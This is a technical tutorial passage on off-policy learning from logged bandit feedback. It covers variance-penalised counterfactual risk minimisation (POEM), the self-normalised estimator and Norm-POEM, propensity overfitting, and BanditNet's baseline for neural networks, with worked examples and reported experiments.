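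The variance penalty can encourage over-representation instead of preventing it. In the earlier example, a site chose between two adverts by coin toss for a million different visitors. Here the better advert has a shifted loss of −1 and the other has a shifted loss of −0.5. (The worst loss, 0, is for complaints, and neither advert provokes any.) The best policy has a weight of 2 on about half the records and 0 on the rest, so its weighted losses are −2 or 0, with an average of about −1 and a standard deviation of about 1. A policy that repeats every logged advert has a weight of 2 on every record, so its weighted losses are −2 or −1, with an average of about −1.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. The repeating policy has a lower estimate and a smaller penalty, so the learner will choose it over the best policy whatever the value of λ.

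Raising λ too far brings back the other form of propensity overfitting. If a policy never chooses the logged actions, all its weighted losses are 0, so its penalty is also 0. It therefore scores better than any policy with a penalty larger than its estimated benefit. The table shows this for the news site's five visits, two of which ended in a click. The third policy can tell the visitors apart and shows each one the advert they did not see.

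| Policy | Estimate | √(Var(u)/n) | Total with λ = 1 | Total with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | −0.40 | 0.24 | −0.16 | 0.09 |
| Target policy | −0.76 | 0.47 | −0.29 | 0.17 |
| Avoids all five logged adverts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 1, the learner picks the target policy. With λ = 2, it picks the policy that avoids the log, about which the log contains no information. Swaminathan and Joachims knew of this danger and suggest, as a rule of thumb, keeping λ small enough that the logging policy's total is negative, which here means below about 1.6. They also warn against setting the cap M too low. If every weight exceeds the cap, every policy has the same estimate, M times the average logged loss, and the learner can't distinguish between them.

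### The POEM algorithm

Swaminathan and Joachims turned the objective into an algorithm called POEM, short for Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models. It searches over policies of the form

π_θ(a|x) = exp(θ · φ(x,a)) / Z(x)

Here φ(x,a) is a list of numerical features of the context and the action, and θ is the list of parameters that the learner adjusts. Z(x) is the sum of exp(θ · φ(x,a)) over all actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. With 22 yes-or-no labels, this sum has 4,194,304 terms, one for each possible answer. In the experiments it splits into a product with one factor per label, so the computer calculates only 22 factors.

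The penalty makes training harder. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train on large datasets, adjusts the parameters using a small batch of records at a time. This works when the objective is a sum with one term per record, but the standard deviation isn't such a sum because it depends on the average over the whole log. POEM replaces it with an upper bound that is a sum over records.

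Let s₀ and ū₀ be the standard deviation and the mean of the weighted losses at the current parameters. The square-root curve lies on or below each of its tangents, so

√Var(u) ≤ s₀/2 + Var(u) / (2s₀)

The variance itself is (Σuᵢ² − nū²) / (n − 1), where ū is the mean at the new parameters. The curve −ū² also lies on or below its tangents, which gives −ū² ≤ ū₀² − 2ū₀ū. Substituting this into the first inequality leaves

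√Var(u) ≤ A Σuᵢ + B Σuᵢ² + C

with A = −ū₀ / ((n − 1)s₀) and B = 1 / (2(n − 1)s₀). C is also fixed by the current parameters. The two sides are equal at those parameters, so any change that lowers the right-hand side must lower the standard deviation too. POEM calculates A and B at the start of each pass through the log, treats them as constants while it works through the batches, and then calculates them again.

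On TMC, a training run took an average of 276 seconds with this method and 950 seconds with a batch method that uses the whole log at every step. Stochastic training without the penalty took 49 seconds. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) still criticises the variance penalty for needing a pass over all the data, which scales poorly.

Clipping limits over-representation during training. Once a record's weight reaches the cap M, raising the probability of its action further no longer lowers the objective. But the limit is loose because useful caps are large. Swaminathan and Joachims report that a cap of 100 worked well on all their datasets.

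### Experiments on four datasets

Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four multi-label datasets, using the supervised-to-bandit conversion described earlier. They repeated the experiment ten times, training the logging policy on a different 5 per cent of the labelled examples each time. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test example (the Hamming loss) for the batch versions of both methods. The last column gives the same measure for a supervised model of the same form, trained on all the correct labels.

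| Dataset | Labels per example | Logging policy | IPS | POEM | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 6 | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 0.659 |
| Yeast | 14 | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 22 | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 1.189 |
| LYRL | 4 | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.222 |

POEM beat IPS on every dataset, and each difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but the differences varied greatly in size. The penalty accounted for about half of POEM's improvement over the logging policy on TMC, 15 per cent on Yeast, 7 per cent on Scene and less than 1 per cent on LYRL. On the last three, most of the improvement came from importance weighting with negative losses, which IPS also used. Both methods remained far behind the model trained with full labels.

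The penalty helped more when both methods used stochastic gradient descent. On Scene, IPS scored 1.519, barely better than the logging policy, while POEM scored 1.143. This comparison is harder to interpret because changing the training method alone changed the IPS score by 0.33, about 13 times the penalty's gain on Scene with batch training. On TMC, POEM did worse with stochastic training than with batch training, scoring 2.522.

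A learned policy picks its answers at random according to its probabilities, but a company could deploy it to always give the most probable answer. Doing so with the policies that POEM learned through stochastic training reduced the loss from 4.517 to 4.065 on Yeast and from 2.522 to 2.299 on TMC, and made no difference on Scene.

Swaminathan and Joachims also varied the logging policy. On Yeast, they trained it on between 1 and 100 per cent of the labels, and POEM always found a policy at least as good. On LYRL, they made the logging policy more deterministic by multiplying its parameters by a factor α, which concentrates probability on the most probable answers. As long as some randomness remained, POEM beat both the logging policy and a version of it that always gives its most probable answer. From α = 16 upwards, POEM only matched that deterministic version.

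In this last result, POEM did no worse than the system it learned from. They took this as evidence that CRM is robust, but over-representation would produce the same result. When the logging policy is nearly deterministic, the log contains little except the answers that policy chooses most often, and a learner that lowers its estimated risk by repeating logged answers will copy them. Copying is harmless if the logging policy is good, but matching that policy's performance isn't evidence that the learner can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

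The one trial on real data used a system at the financial company Bloomberg that chose the best answer to a query, or no answer, from a pool of candidates. The system logged about 4,000 randomised choices for training, along with users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down. POEM's policy improved this feedback by more than 30 per cent over the existing system, while the policy from IPS without the penalty was 3.5 per cent worse than that system. Both figures are IPS estimates on about 500 held-out records, and nobody reported a live test. The results suggest that the penalty helps, but importance-weighted estimates on so few records can be far off.

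### The bound for flexible policy classes

The bound covers every policy in the class, so it still holds in the example of the million visitors, where a policy with an impossibly low estimate beat the best one. But the capacity term there is so large that the bound, though true, is no longer useful.

Suppose that contexts never repeat and that the class contains every deterministic policy. Suppose also that 2n records have a loss of −1 and propensities low enough for the weight of any repeated action to reach the cap. A policy can repeat or avoid the logged action in each record independently, so the class can produce 2²ⁿ clearly different lists of weighted losses, and log N is at least 1.39n. The third term of the bound, 15MQ/(n − 1), is then more than 20M for any number of records. The estimate can't be lower than −M, so the bound on the risk is always above 19M. This bound is uninformative,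 because every shifted loss is at most 0 and the risk is therefore already known to be at most 0.

The bound eventually becomes informative if contexts repeat. In the earlier example with 100 contexts and 100 actions, the shifted losses are −1 for the right action and 0 for the others. The policies then differ only in which contexts they get right, so N is at most 2¹⁰⁰. With a cap of 100, the third term falls below 1, the whole range of the loss, after about 110,000 records.

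POEM's policy class is less flexible than one that contains every deterministic policy, but on TMC its policies still have about 670,000 parameters (30,438 features for each of 22 labels). The learner trains on about 65,000 records, so the bound may well be uninformative there too.

Only the bound's capacity term reflects how easily a policy class can memorise a log, but the training objective omits it because it is the same for every policy. *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (2022) argues that the capacity is impossible to compute even for simple policy classes, and that replacing it with a tuning parameter leaves the learned policy without a guarantee. It also cites experiments by other researchers in which learning with the variance penalty failed to improve on the logging policy. London and Sandler's bound replaces the covering number with a measure of how far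 the learned policy is from a reference policy, such as the logging policy.

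## What does dividing by the sum of the weights fix?

Even with CRM's variance penalty, a learner can lower its estimated risk by adding weight to the whole log. Swaminathan and Joachims removed this incentive with the *self-normalised estimator*, or SNIPS, which divides the weighted sum of the losses by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records, as IPS does.

### The estimator as a ratio

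The expected weight, E[w], is 1 for every fixed policy, so dividing by it changes nothing:

R(π) = E[wδ] = E[wδ] / E[w]

IPS estimates the numerator from the log and uses the known value of 1 for the denominator. SNIPS estimates both from the same log:

R̂_SN(π) = Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ = R̂(π) / Ŝ

Dividing by an estimate instead of the known number of records can help because the numerator and denominator tend to err in the same direction. If a log happens to contain too many records with large weights, both are usually too large, and the division cancels part of the error. On the news site's five visits, the weighted losses add up to 1.70 and the weights to 5.5, so the SNIPS estimate is 0.309, compared with 0.34 for IPS.

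Adding a constant C to every loss now does what it should:

Σᵢ wᵢ(δᵢ + C) / Σᵢ wᵢ = R̂_SN(π) + C

SNIPS is therefore equivariant whatever the log's mean weight. Adding 1 to each of the five losses raises the SNIPS estimate from 0.309 to 1.309, whereas the IPS estimate rose from 0.34 to 1.44.

The SNIPS estimate also stays between the lowest and highest observed losses, because it is a weighted average of them. Each record's share of the total weight, wᵢ / Σw, is at least 0, and the shares add up to 1. A learner can still overfit, but it can no longer reach an estimate of −100 when no loss is below −2.

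### Bias and consistency

Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces some bias, which is easiest to see with a single record. The weight cancels, so the estimate is that record's loss. The expected value of that loss is the risk of the logging policy, whatever the target policy is (provided the weight isn't 0).

Suppose a site chooses between two adverts by tossing a fair coin. Everyone clicks on the first, so its loss is 0, and nobody clicks on the second, so its loss is 1. A target policy that shows the first advert 90 per cent of the time has a risk of 0.1, and its weights are 1.8 and 0.2. The SNIPS estimate averages 0.5 with one record, 0.3 with two, about 0.118 with ten and about 0.1015 with a hundred.

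To see why the bias shrinks like this, subtract the true risk from the estimate:

R̂_SN(π) − R(π) = [ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(δᵢ − R(π)) ] / Ŝ

The bracket has an expected value of 0. If Ŝ were always 1 there would be no bias, so bias arises only because Ŝ varies together with the bracket. Each of them typically strays from its expected value by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and the bias comes from the product of the two deviations, which is proportional to 1/n. London, Buchholz and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking*, prove that the bias is at most

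M (6σ² + 2σ) / n

where M is the range of the loss and σ² is the variance of the weights. For the two adverts this gives 5.44/n, nearly 40 times the actual bias in a large log. In the earlier example with 100 contexts and 100 actions, the weights have a variance of 99 and the bound is about 614/n, so it is uninformative for a log of a few hundred records.

SNIPS is also *consistent*, meaning it converges to the true risk as the log grows. By the law of large numbers, the average of wδ converges to R(π) and the average of w converges to 1, so their ratio converges to R(π). Like the proof that IPS is unbiased, this argument doesn't apply to a policy that a learner picks because its estimate is low. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* partly addresses this gap by deriving a lower bound on a policy's value from SNIPS, which can be used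 to choose among a set of candidate policies.

### Precision compared with IPS

Bias is rarely the main source of error, because the standard error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. With a hundred records of the two adverts, the standard error of SNIPS is about 0.018, twelve times its bias. IPS does better here, with a standard error of 0.01. But if the analyst records a click as −1 and no click as 0, the standard error of IPS rises to 0.09, while that of SNIPS doesn't change.

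SNIPS is thus a safe choice but not always the most precise one. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, compare it with a version of IPS that subtracts a constant from every reward before weighting and adds it back at the end. They show that, in a large log, SNIPS behaves like this version with the constant set to the policy's true value. A different constant usually gives a smaller error. For the two adverts the best constant, in terms of losses, is −0.125. The first advert then contributes −0.125 + 1.8 × 0.125 = 0.1 and the second −0.125 + 0.2 × 1.125 = 0.1, so the estimate is exact for every log. The errors cancel perfectly only because this case is so simple, and the analyst normally has to estimate the best constant from the log, which brings back a bias of order 1/n. Jeunen and Gupta still consider SNIPS a convenient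 default for very small logs.

*Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* proposes dividing by a combination of the number of records and the sum of the weights. Choosing the combination from the data gives an asymptotic variance no higher than that of IPS or SNIPS.

These points concern evaluating a fixed policy. For learning, it matters more that the learner can't lower its estimated risk just by changing the mean weight.

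### The ten-record example again

In the log of ten distinct contexts where no logged action was the right one, the memorising policy had an IPS estimate of −100. All its weights are 100 and all its losses are −1, so SNIPS gives

(10 × 100 × −1) / (10 × 100) = −1

If the policy is also wrong in the other 90 contexts, this is its true risk. Adding 2 to every loss changes the estimate to 1, which is again correct.

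SNIPS doesn't give the memorising policy an absurdly good score, but it can't identify the best policy in a log that never shows that policy's choices. Most logs with ten records are like this. The best policy's weights are then all 0, so its SNIPS estimate is 0/0. The same is true of every other policy that avoids all the logged actions, so SNIPS, like IPS, can't distinguish those policies from the best one.

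If one record matches the best policy's action, all of that policy's weight falls on that record. The record's loss is −2, so the policy's estimate is also −2. The memorising policy's estimate is −1.1, so the two are ranked correctly. But any policy that repeats the one right action and avoids the nine wrong ones also scores −2. A policy picked at random from among these would have a true risk of about −1.02 on average, compared with −1.01 for guessing. The ties disappear only when policies can no longer avoid the unfavourable records. The log would need about 98,000 records on average to contain every combination of context and action.

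### Norm-POEM

Swaminathan and Joachims built SNIPS into their CRM algorithm and called the result Norm-POEM. It searches the same class of policies as POEM and still adds a penalty for uncertainty, but it needs a new formula for the variance because SNIPS is a ratio. In a large log, Ŝ is close to 1, so the error of SNIPS is close to the average of w(δ − R(π)). The variance of that average is E[w²(δ − R(π))²]/n. Replacing the unknown quantities with estimates from the log gives

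V = Σᵢ wᵢ²(δᵢ − R̂_SN)² / (Σᵢ wᵢ)²

The learner minimises R̂_SN plus λ times the square root of V. For the five visits, √V is 0.20 whether a click counts as 0 or as −1. The corresponding figure for IPS is 0.17 when a click counts as 0 and 0.47 when it counts as −1, so the choice of scale would change how strongly POEM penalises the same policy.

Norm-POEM keeps the cap on the weights, which guarantees finite variance. It can't use POEM's method for training on small batches, so it processes the whole log at every step. It was faster than POEM when POEM was also trained on the whole log, taking 228 seconds against 717 on TMC and 143 against 617 on LYRL. It needed fewer steps and converged to much smaller parameters than POEM.

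### Results on the four datasets

The experiments repeated the set-up used for POEM, with ten runs per dataset and both algorithms trained on the whole log at once. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test example. "SNIPS alone" is Norm-POEM without the variance penalty.

| Dataset | Logging policy | POEM | SNIPS alone | Norm-POEM | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.511 | 1.200 | 1.072 | 1.045 | 0.657 |
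| Yeast | 5.577 | 4.520 | 3.905 | 3.876 | 2.830 |
| TMC | 3.442 | 2.152 | 3.609 | 2.072 | 1.187 |
| LYRL | 1.459 | 0.914 | 0.806 | 0.799 | 0.222 |

Norm-POEM beat POEM on all four datasets, and each difference was significant at the 5 per cent level. It closed 38 per cent of the gap between POEM and the fully supervised model on Yeast, 29 per cent on Scene, 17 per cent on LYRL and 8 per cent on TMC. It also beat POEM at every log size in a single run on Yeast, with feedback collected over 1 to 256 passes through the training data.

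The results varied a good deal from run to run. Norm-POEM beat POEM in nine of the ten Yeast runs that Swaminathan and Joachims listed in their reply to the NIPS reviewers, although they wrote that it won all ten. In the fifth run, POEM got 4.206 labels wrong and Norm-POEM 4.359. The size of the gain also depended heavily on the logging policy. Norm-POEM's advantage averaged 1.23 labels in the five runs where the logging policy got fewer than 5.5 labels wrong, and 0.06 in the other five, where the logging policy was slightly worse.

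Shifting the losses gives the clearest evidence about propensity overfitting. The results below are for TMC, where POEM did worst in the earlier comparison of positive and negative losses.

| Algorithm | Losses | Mean weight | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| POEM | Positive | 0.000 | 17.305 |
| POEM | Negative | 2.802 | 2.152 |
| Norm-POEM | Positive | 0.941 | 2.079 |
| Norm-POEM | Negative | 0.938 | 2.072 |

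With SNIPS, the sign of the losses hardly matters. The pattern was the same on the other datasets, where Norm-POEM's mean weights all lay between 0.82 and 0.98, and its test loss changed by at most 0.013 when the losses changed sign. The SNIPS formula doesn't keep the mean weight near 1, since halving every weight leaves the estimate unchanged. The mean weight probably stayed there because moving it would not have improved the learner's objective.

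SNIPS alone beat POEM on three of the datasets, and adding the penalty then helped little. On TMC, SNIPS alone got an average of 3.609 labels wrong, worse than the logging policy. In the earlier CRM experiments, plain IPS with negative losses and no penalty had scored 2.808 on the same dataset. So fixing the problem with the mean weight was not enough to produce a good policy on TMC, and most of Norm-POEM's success there depended on the penalty.

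### Giving weight only to the best records

Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the incentive to repeat every logged output, because raising the probability of a bad output now takes weight away from better ones. But in a companion to their theorem about IPS, Lawrence and colleagues prove that SNIPS has its own weakness: its estimate reaches its best value when at least one of the records with the best observed feedback has a positive probability and every other record has a probability of 0.

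The proof relies on SNIPS being a weighted average. Such an average equals the lowest loss in the log only if all the weight is on records with that loss. Any weight on other records, even ones that are almost as good, puts the policy's estimated loss above that minimum.

In this example, a site logged three visitors and showed each of them one of three adverts, chosen uniformly at random, so every propensity is 1/3. The last column lists the outcomes the other two adverts would have led to, which the learner can't see.

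| Visitor | Logged loss | Losses of the other two adverts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.3 and 1.0 |

A sensible policy would repeat the first two adverts and replace the third with the one that has a loss of 0.3. The next table compares this policy with three others.

| Policy | Weights | SNIPS estimate | True average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
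| Repeats all three adverts | 3, 3, 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Repeats the first two, replaces the third well | 3, 3, 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Repeats the first, shows the others their worst advert | 3, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Shows the first visitor the logged advert once in 1,000 times, and otherwise shows everyone their worst advert | 0.003, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.83 |

The last two policies have the lowest estimates and the highest true losses. Both are worse than the logging policy, whose average loss for these visitors is 0.59. The second visitor's advert was good, but dropping it lowers the estimate from 0.15 to 0.10. The freed probability has to go to some other advert, and the estimate is the same whichever advert gets it. Lawrence and colleagues warn that the freed probability can go to worse outputs and make the new system worse than the one that collected the log.

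The mean weight isn't a reliable check for the problem, since it is exactly 1 for the third policy in the table and 2 for the sensible policy. Norm-POEM's penalty doesn't help either. If all the weight is on records with the same loss, every nonzero weight in the formula for V multiplies a difference of 0, so V is 0. The sensible policy has a √V of about 0.035, so the penalty would make it look slightly worse still.

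These policies treat each visitor separately. POEM and Norm-POEM search a more restricted class of policies, which treat visitors with similar features similarly, so the learner can't always drop one good record without affecting others. This probably explains part of Norm-POEM's success. TMC, where SNIPS alone failed, has by far the most parameters per record of the three datasets with more than four labels, but the experiments didn't test whether this weakness caused the failure.

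### Early stopping and loss models

A learner that improves its policy in small steps doesn't reach the extreme solution at once. The effect of a small proportional change in one record's weight is

∂R̂_SN / ∂log wᵢ = (wᵢ / Σw) (δᵢ − R̂_SN)

The learner raises the probability of a logged action if its loss is below the current estimate and lowers it if its loss is above. If training on the three visitors starts from the logging policy, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is 0.4. The learner at first raises the probabilities of the first advert (loss 0.1) and the second (0.2), and lowers that of the third (0.9). It starts to lower the probability of the second advert only when the estimate has fallen below 0.2.

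*Early stopping* relies on this order. The analyst checks the policy on separate validation records during training and stops when the policy no longer improves, ideally before the learner has discarded records that are good but not the best. But early stopping doesn't determine where the freed probability goes. A policy that repeats the first two adverts and shows the third visitor the advert with a loss of 1.0 still has an estimate of 0.15, although its true average loss is 0.43.

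A loss model deals with this directly, because it also scores actions that the log doesn't contain. Lawrence and colleagues recommend combining it with the weights, as in the doubly robust estimator, and this combination also did better than reweighting alone in their translation experiments. Even a crude model can be enough. Suppose that it predicts the three logged losses correctly and assigns 0.7 to every other advert. The correction terms are then all 0, and the estimates are the averages of the predictions:

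- 0.40 for repeating all three adverts
- 0.33 for repeating the first two and replacing the third
- 0.50 for repeating only the first

The learner now keeps the second advert, because replacing it would raise the predicted loss from 0.2 to 0.7. It still has no basis for choosing between the two replacements for the third visitor, since the model predicts the same loss for both. If the model had predicted too low a loss for every unlogged advert, such as 0.1, the policy that repeats only the first advert would again have the lowest estimated loss.

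## How does a baseline do the same work in a neural network?

Norm-POEM has to process the whole log at every step, which is too slow for a large neural network. *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke, 2018) replaces the division in SNIPS with a subtraction, so a network can learn from mini-batches, which are small random samples of the records. Its method, BanditNet, subtracts a constant called a *baseline* from every loss before weighting, and tries several constants to find a good one.

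### Why a ratio resists mini-batches

A network learns by following the gradient, which lists how the objective changes with each parameter. The IPS estimate is the mean of one term per record, so the gradient from a random batch equals the full-data gradient on average.

SNIPS divides one sum by another. In a batch of one record, the weight cancels, so the policy no longer affects the estimate and the gradient is zero, although the gradient for the whole log usually isn't. Larger batches reduce this error but don't remove it.

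Joachims and colleagues prove that no rule can compute a gradient from each record alone such that these gradients always average to the SNIPS gradient of the whole log. If such a rule existed, replacing record A with record B would change the average by an amount that depended only on A, B and the number of records. But the change in the SNIPS gradient also depends on the rest of the log, because all the records share one denominator.

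### From a constraint to a baseline

Suppose the policy with the lowest SNIPS estimate has a mean weight of S*. Among policies with that mean weight, SNIPS divides every IPS estimate by S*, so the policy with the lowest IPS estimate also has the lowest SNIPS estimate. The learner could therefore find this policy by minimising R̂(π) subject to Ŝ = S*.

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns such a constraint into an extra term in the objective:

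R̂(π) − λ (Ŝ − S*) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (δᵢ − λ) + λS*

From here on, λ is the baseline and no longer the strength of CRM's variance penalty. The term λS* is the same for every policy, so the learner can ignore it. The remaining objective is ordinary IPS with λ subtracted from every loss. It has one term per record, so the learner can train on mini-batches.

Nobody knows S* in advance, so Joachims and colleagues choose several values of λ instead of fixing S* and looking for the λ that enforces it. They train one network for each value, calculate each network's mean weight and SNIPS estimate, and keep the network with the lowest SNIPS estimate.

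The search is orderly because the mean weight rises with λ. Suppose policy A is the best for λ_A and policy B is the best for a larger value, λ_B. If neither is also the best for the other value, then

R̂(A) − λ_A Ŝ(A) < R̂(B) − λ_A Ŝ(B)

R̂(B) − λ_B Ŝ(B) < R̂(A) − λ_B Ŝ(A)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the risk estimates leaves (λ_B − λ_A)(Ŝ(B) − Ŝ(A)) > 0, so B has the larger mean weight.

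The search can also stay close to a mean weight of 1. With a million records and no propensity below 0.01, a bound in the same paper shows that the mean weight of the truly best policy is within 0.15 of 1 with a probability of about 98 per cent.

### How λ changes the winner on four records

Suppose a site tossed a coin to choose between two adverts for each of four visitors, and the logged losses were 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The learner can choose among three policies. The first gives every logged advert a probability of 0.1, the second gives each 0.9, and the third, a selective policy, gives 0.9 to the first two and 0.1 to the others. The last three columns show the average of w(δ − λ), which the learner minimises.

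| Policy | Weights | Mean weight | SNIPS | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the logged adverts | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Selective | 1.8, 1.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.28 | −0.78 |
| Repeats the logged adverts | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.90 |

Minimising the shifted loss picks the avoiding policy at λ = 0, which is plain IPS, and the repeating policy at λ = 1, where every shifted loss is negative. For any λ between 0.15 and 0.85, it picks the selective policy, which has the best SNIPS estimate of the three.

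The example works because the learner has only three policies to choose from. If it could treat each visitor separately, it would repeat every advert with a loss below λ and avoid the rest. With λ = 0.15, it would repeat only the first advert. This policy has a SNIPS estimate of 0.1, and BanditNet would select it over one that also repeated the second advert. BanditNet therefore has the same weakness that Lawrence and colleagues found in SNIPS.

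### The image experiment

Joachims and colleagues tested BanditNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained ResNet-20, a standard image-recognition network, with the shifted IPS objective instead of its usual one. A hand-coded logging policy guessed a category for each training image and was wrong about 49 per cent of the time. The log recorded each guess, its propensity and whether it was right (a loss of 0) or wrong (a loss of 1).

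The learned networks were far better than the logging policy. Their error on test images fell from 13 per cent to 8.2 per cent as the log grew to about 250,000 records, when they matched the same network trained on the correct labels. Each network trained for 1,000 passes, well past convergence, so early stopping can't explain the result. The experiment used no variance penalty because CIFAR-10 has no separate validation set for choosing the penalty's strength.

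Matching full-label training is less remarkable here because the logs probably reveal most of the correct labels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 250,000 records provide about five guesses per image, and a loss of 0 shows that a guess is correct. If the logging policy's mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the images, about 97 per cent of images would have at least one correct guess. Few advertising logs are this informative, since a click on one advert doesn't show that every other advert would have failed.

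The network's test error depended heavily on the baseline λ. Of the nine values tried, from 0.65 to 1.05 in steps of 0.05, those between 0.8 and 1.0 gave good results, and the error rose on either side. The SNIPS estimates on the training log pointed to roughly the same range, so an analyst could have found it without the test labels. Without a baseline (λ = 0), the network did worse than the logging policy.

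The mean weight rose with λ from below 1 to above 1, as the theory predicts. Its standard error was less than 0.013 for every network, so Joachims and colleagues recommend discarding any network whose mean weight is below 0.974 or above 1.026, which they treat as a sign of propensity overfitting.

The useful range of λ probably reflects how it balances right guesses against wrong ones. After the shift, a right guess has a loss of −λ and a wrong guess has a loss of 1 − λ. With λ = 0.9, a right guess counts nine times as much as a wrong one with the same propensity. That seems sensible here, because a right guess reveals the label and a wrong guess rules out only one of ten categories. With λ = 1, wrong guesses have zero loss and don't affect training. Above 1, their losses are negative too, so training raises the probability of known mistakes.

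### The baseline inside SNIPS

Differentiating the SNIPS ratio shows that it already contains a baseline. By the quotient rule,

∇R̂_SN = [ Σᵢ δᵢ∇wᵢ − R̂_SN Σᵢ ∇wᵢ ] / Σᵢ wᵢ = Σᵢ (δᵢ − R̂_SN) ∇wᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The gradient of the shifted IPS objective is (1/n) Σᵢ (δᵢ − λ)∇wᵢ. It therefore points in the same direction as the SNIPS gradient at any policy whose SNIPS estimate equals λ. In *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024) write the SNIPS gradient as a sum over pairs of records, where each pair contributes in proportion to the difference between its two losses, so a constant added to every loss cancels. They also point out that a doubly robust estimator whose loss model predicts the same number everywhere has the same gradient as BanditNet with λ set to that number.

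The shifted objective can be rewritten to show what λ does to the mean weight:

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (δᵢ − λ) = Ŝ × (R̂_SN − λ)

If λ is above a policy's SNIPS estimate, the bracket is negative and the learner gains by adding weight to the whole log, or by removing weight if λ is below the estimate. Changing the mean weight has no effect only when λ equals the estimate.

This suggests setting λ to the learned policy's own estimated loss, which is also a common choice in reinforcement learning. Joachims and colleagues tried it and found it far from optimal. The estimated loss of their best networks was between 0.083 and 0.130, while good values of λ started at 0.8.

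The two findings are compatible because the gradient formula uses the *current* policy's estimate, which changes during training. An untrained network guesses among ten categories and is wrong about 90 per cent of the time, so SNIPS starts with a baseline of about 0.9. The baseline falls to about 0.1 only once the network classifies well, so a run that uses 0.1 from the start trains very differently.

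A constant of 0.1 also does little to favour a good network. If a network has an estimated loss of 0.1 and a mean weight of 1, its objective is 1 × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0. A network that gives no probability to any logged guess also scores 0. With λ = 0.9, the good network scores −0.8, which is better than the other network's 0. On the four records, the selective policy's estimate of 0.22 was also inside the range where that policy wins, but close to the lower end.

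This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Joachims and colleagues don't state whether the baseline they tried stayed constant or changed with the policy. Norm-POEM, whose baseline changes at every step, did well on all four datasets, though on one it needed the variance penalty. A changing baseline can therefore work in simpler models, but these results don't show whether one would have worked in the image network.

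### How this differs from the baseline in REINFORCE

Baselines have a longer history in *on-policy* learning, where the current policy collects fresh data for each update. The classic method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It changes the parameters according to the average of (δ − λ)∇log π(a|x) over actions that the policy has just taken. The baseline has no effect on this average over all possible samples, because

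Σₐ π(a|x) ∇log π(a|x) = Σₐ ∇π(a|x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. A baseline therefore doesn't change the expected direction of the updates, but it can make individual updates less noisy.

With a fixed log, the baseline adds −λ∇Ŝ to the gradient. This term also averages to 0 over all possible logs, but the learner reuses one log on every pass. ∇Ŝ is generally not 0 in that log, so the term keeps moving the mean weight in one direction. For this reason, Joachims and colleagues doubt that gradient variance is the main issue when learning from a log, and they see the baseline as a way to make the objective equivariant.

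If the learner drops the importance weights, the baseline matters even with unlimited data. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, prove that, in terms of losses, a positive λ then pulls the learned policy towards the logging policy and a negative λ pushes it away. They too found that the best baseline depends on more than the average reward, because it sets the balance between good and bad examples. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that raising λ by a constant is equivalent to adding a term that trains the policy to imitate the logged actions. When the learner is also penalised for moving away from a reference policy, raising λ makes it more cautious about actions that the log covers poorly.

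Even on-policy, a baseline can help in ways other than reducing variance. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show in *Beyond variance reduction* that the choice of baseline can determine whether learning converges. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that, for the natural policy gradient method, the variance is unbounded with or without a baseline equal to the policy's expected reward. That baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive.

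A baseline can increase the variance of the gradient. In an example from *ABC* (2026), a policy chooses between an action with a loss of −1 and one with a loss of 0. Once the policy chooses the better action more than two thirds of the time, using its expected loss as the baseline gives a higher variance than using no baseline. At 90 per cent, the variance is 64 times as large as it would be without one.

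### The baseline with the least variance

For evaluating a fixed policy, the analyst can subtract λ before weighting and add it back afterwards:

R̂_λ(π) = λ + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (δᵢ − λ) = R̂(π) + λ(1 − Ŝ)

The added term is an *additive control variate*, a quantity with a known expected value (here 0) that can cancel some of the estimate's error. If the analyst fixes λ in advance, the estimate remains unbiased, and its variance is

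[ Var(wδ) − 2λ Cov(wδ, w) + λ² Var(w) ] / n

This is a quadratic in λ with its minimum at

λ* = Cov(wδ, w) / Var(w)

For the two adverts in the previous section, the covariance is −0.08 and the variance of the weights is 0.64, so the best constant is −0.125, as stated there.

The best constant for evaluating a policy can lead a learner to choose a different policy. For the selective policy, the estimate of λ* from the four records above is 0.04 / 0.64, or about 0.06. That is below 0.15, so a learner that held λ at this value would choose the avoiding policy instead.

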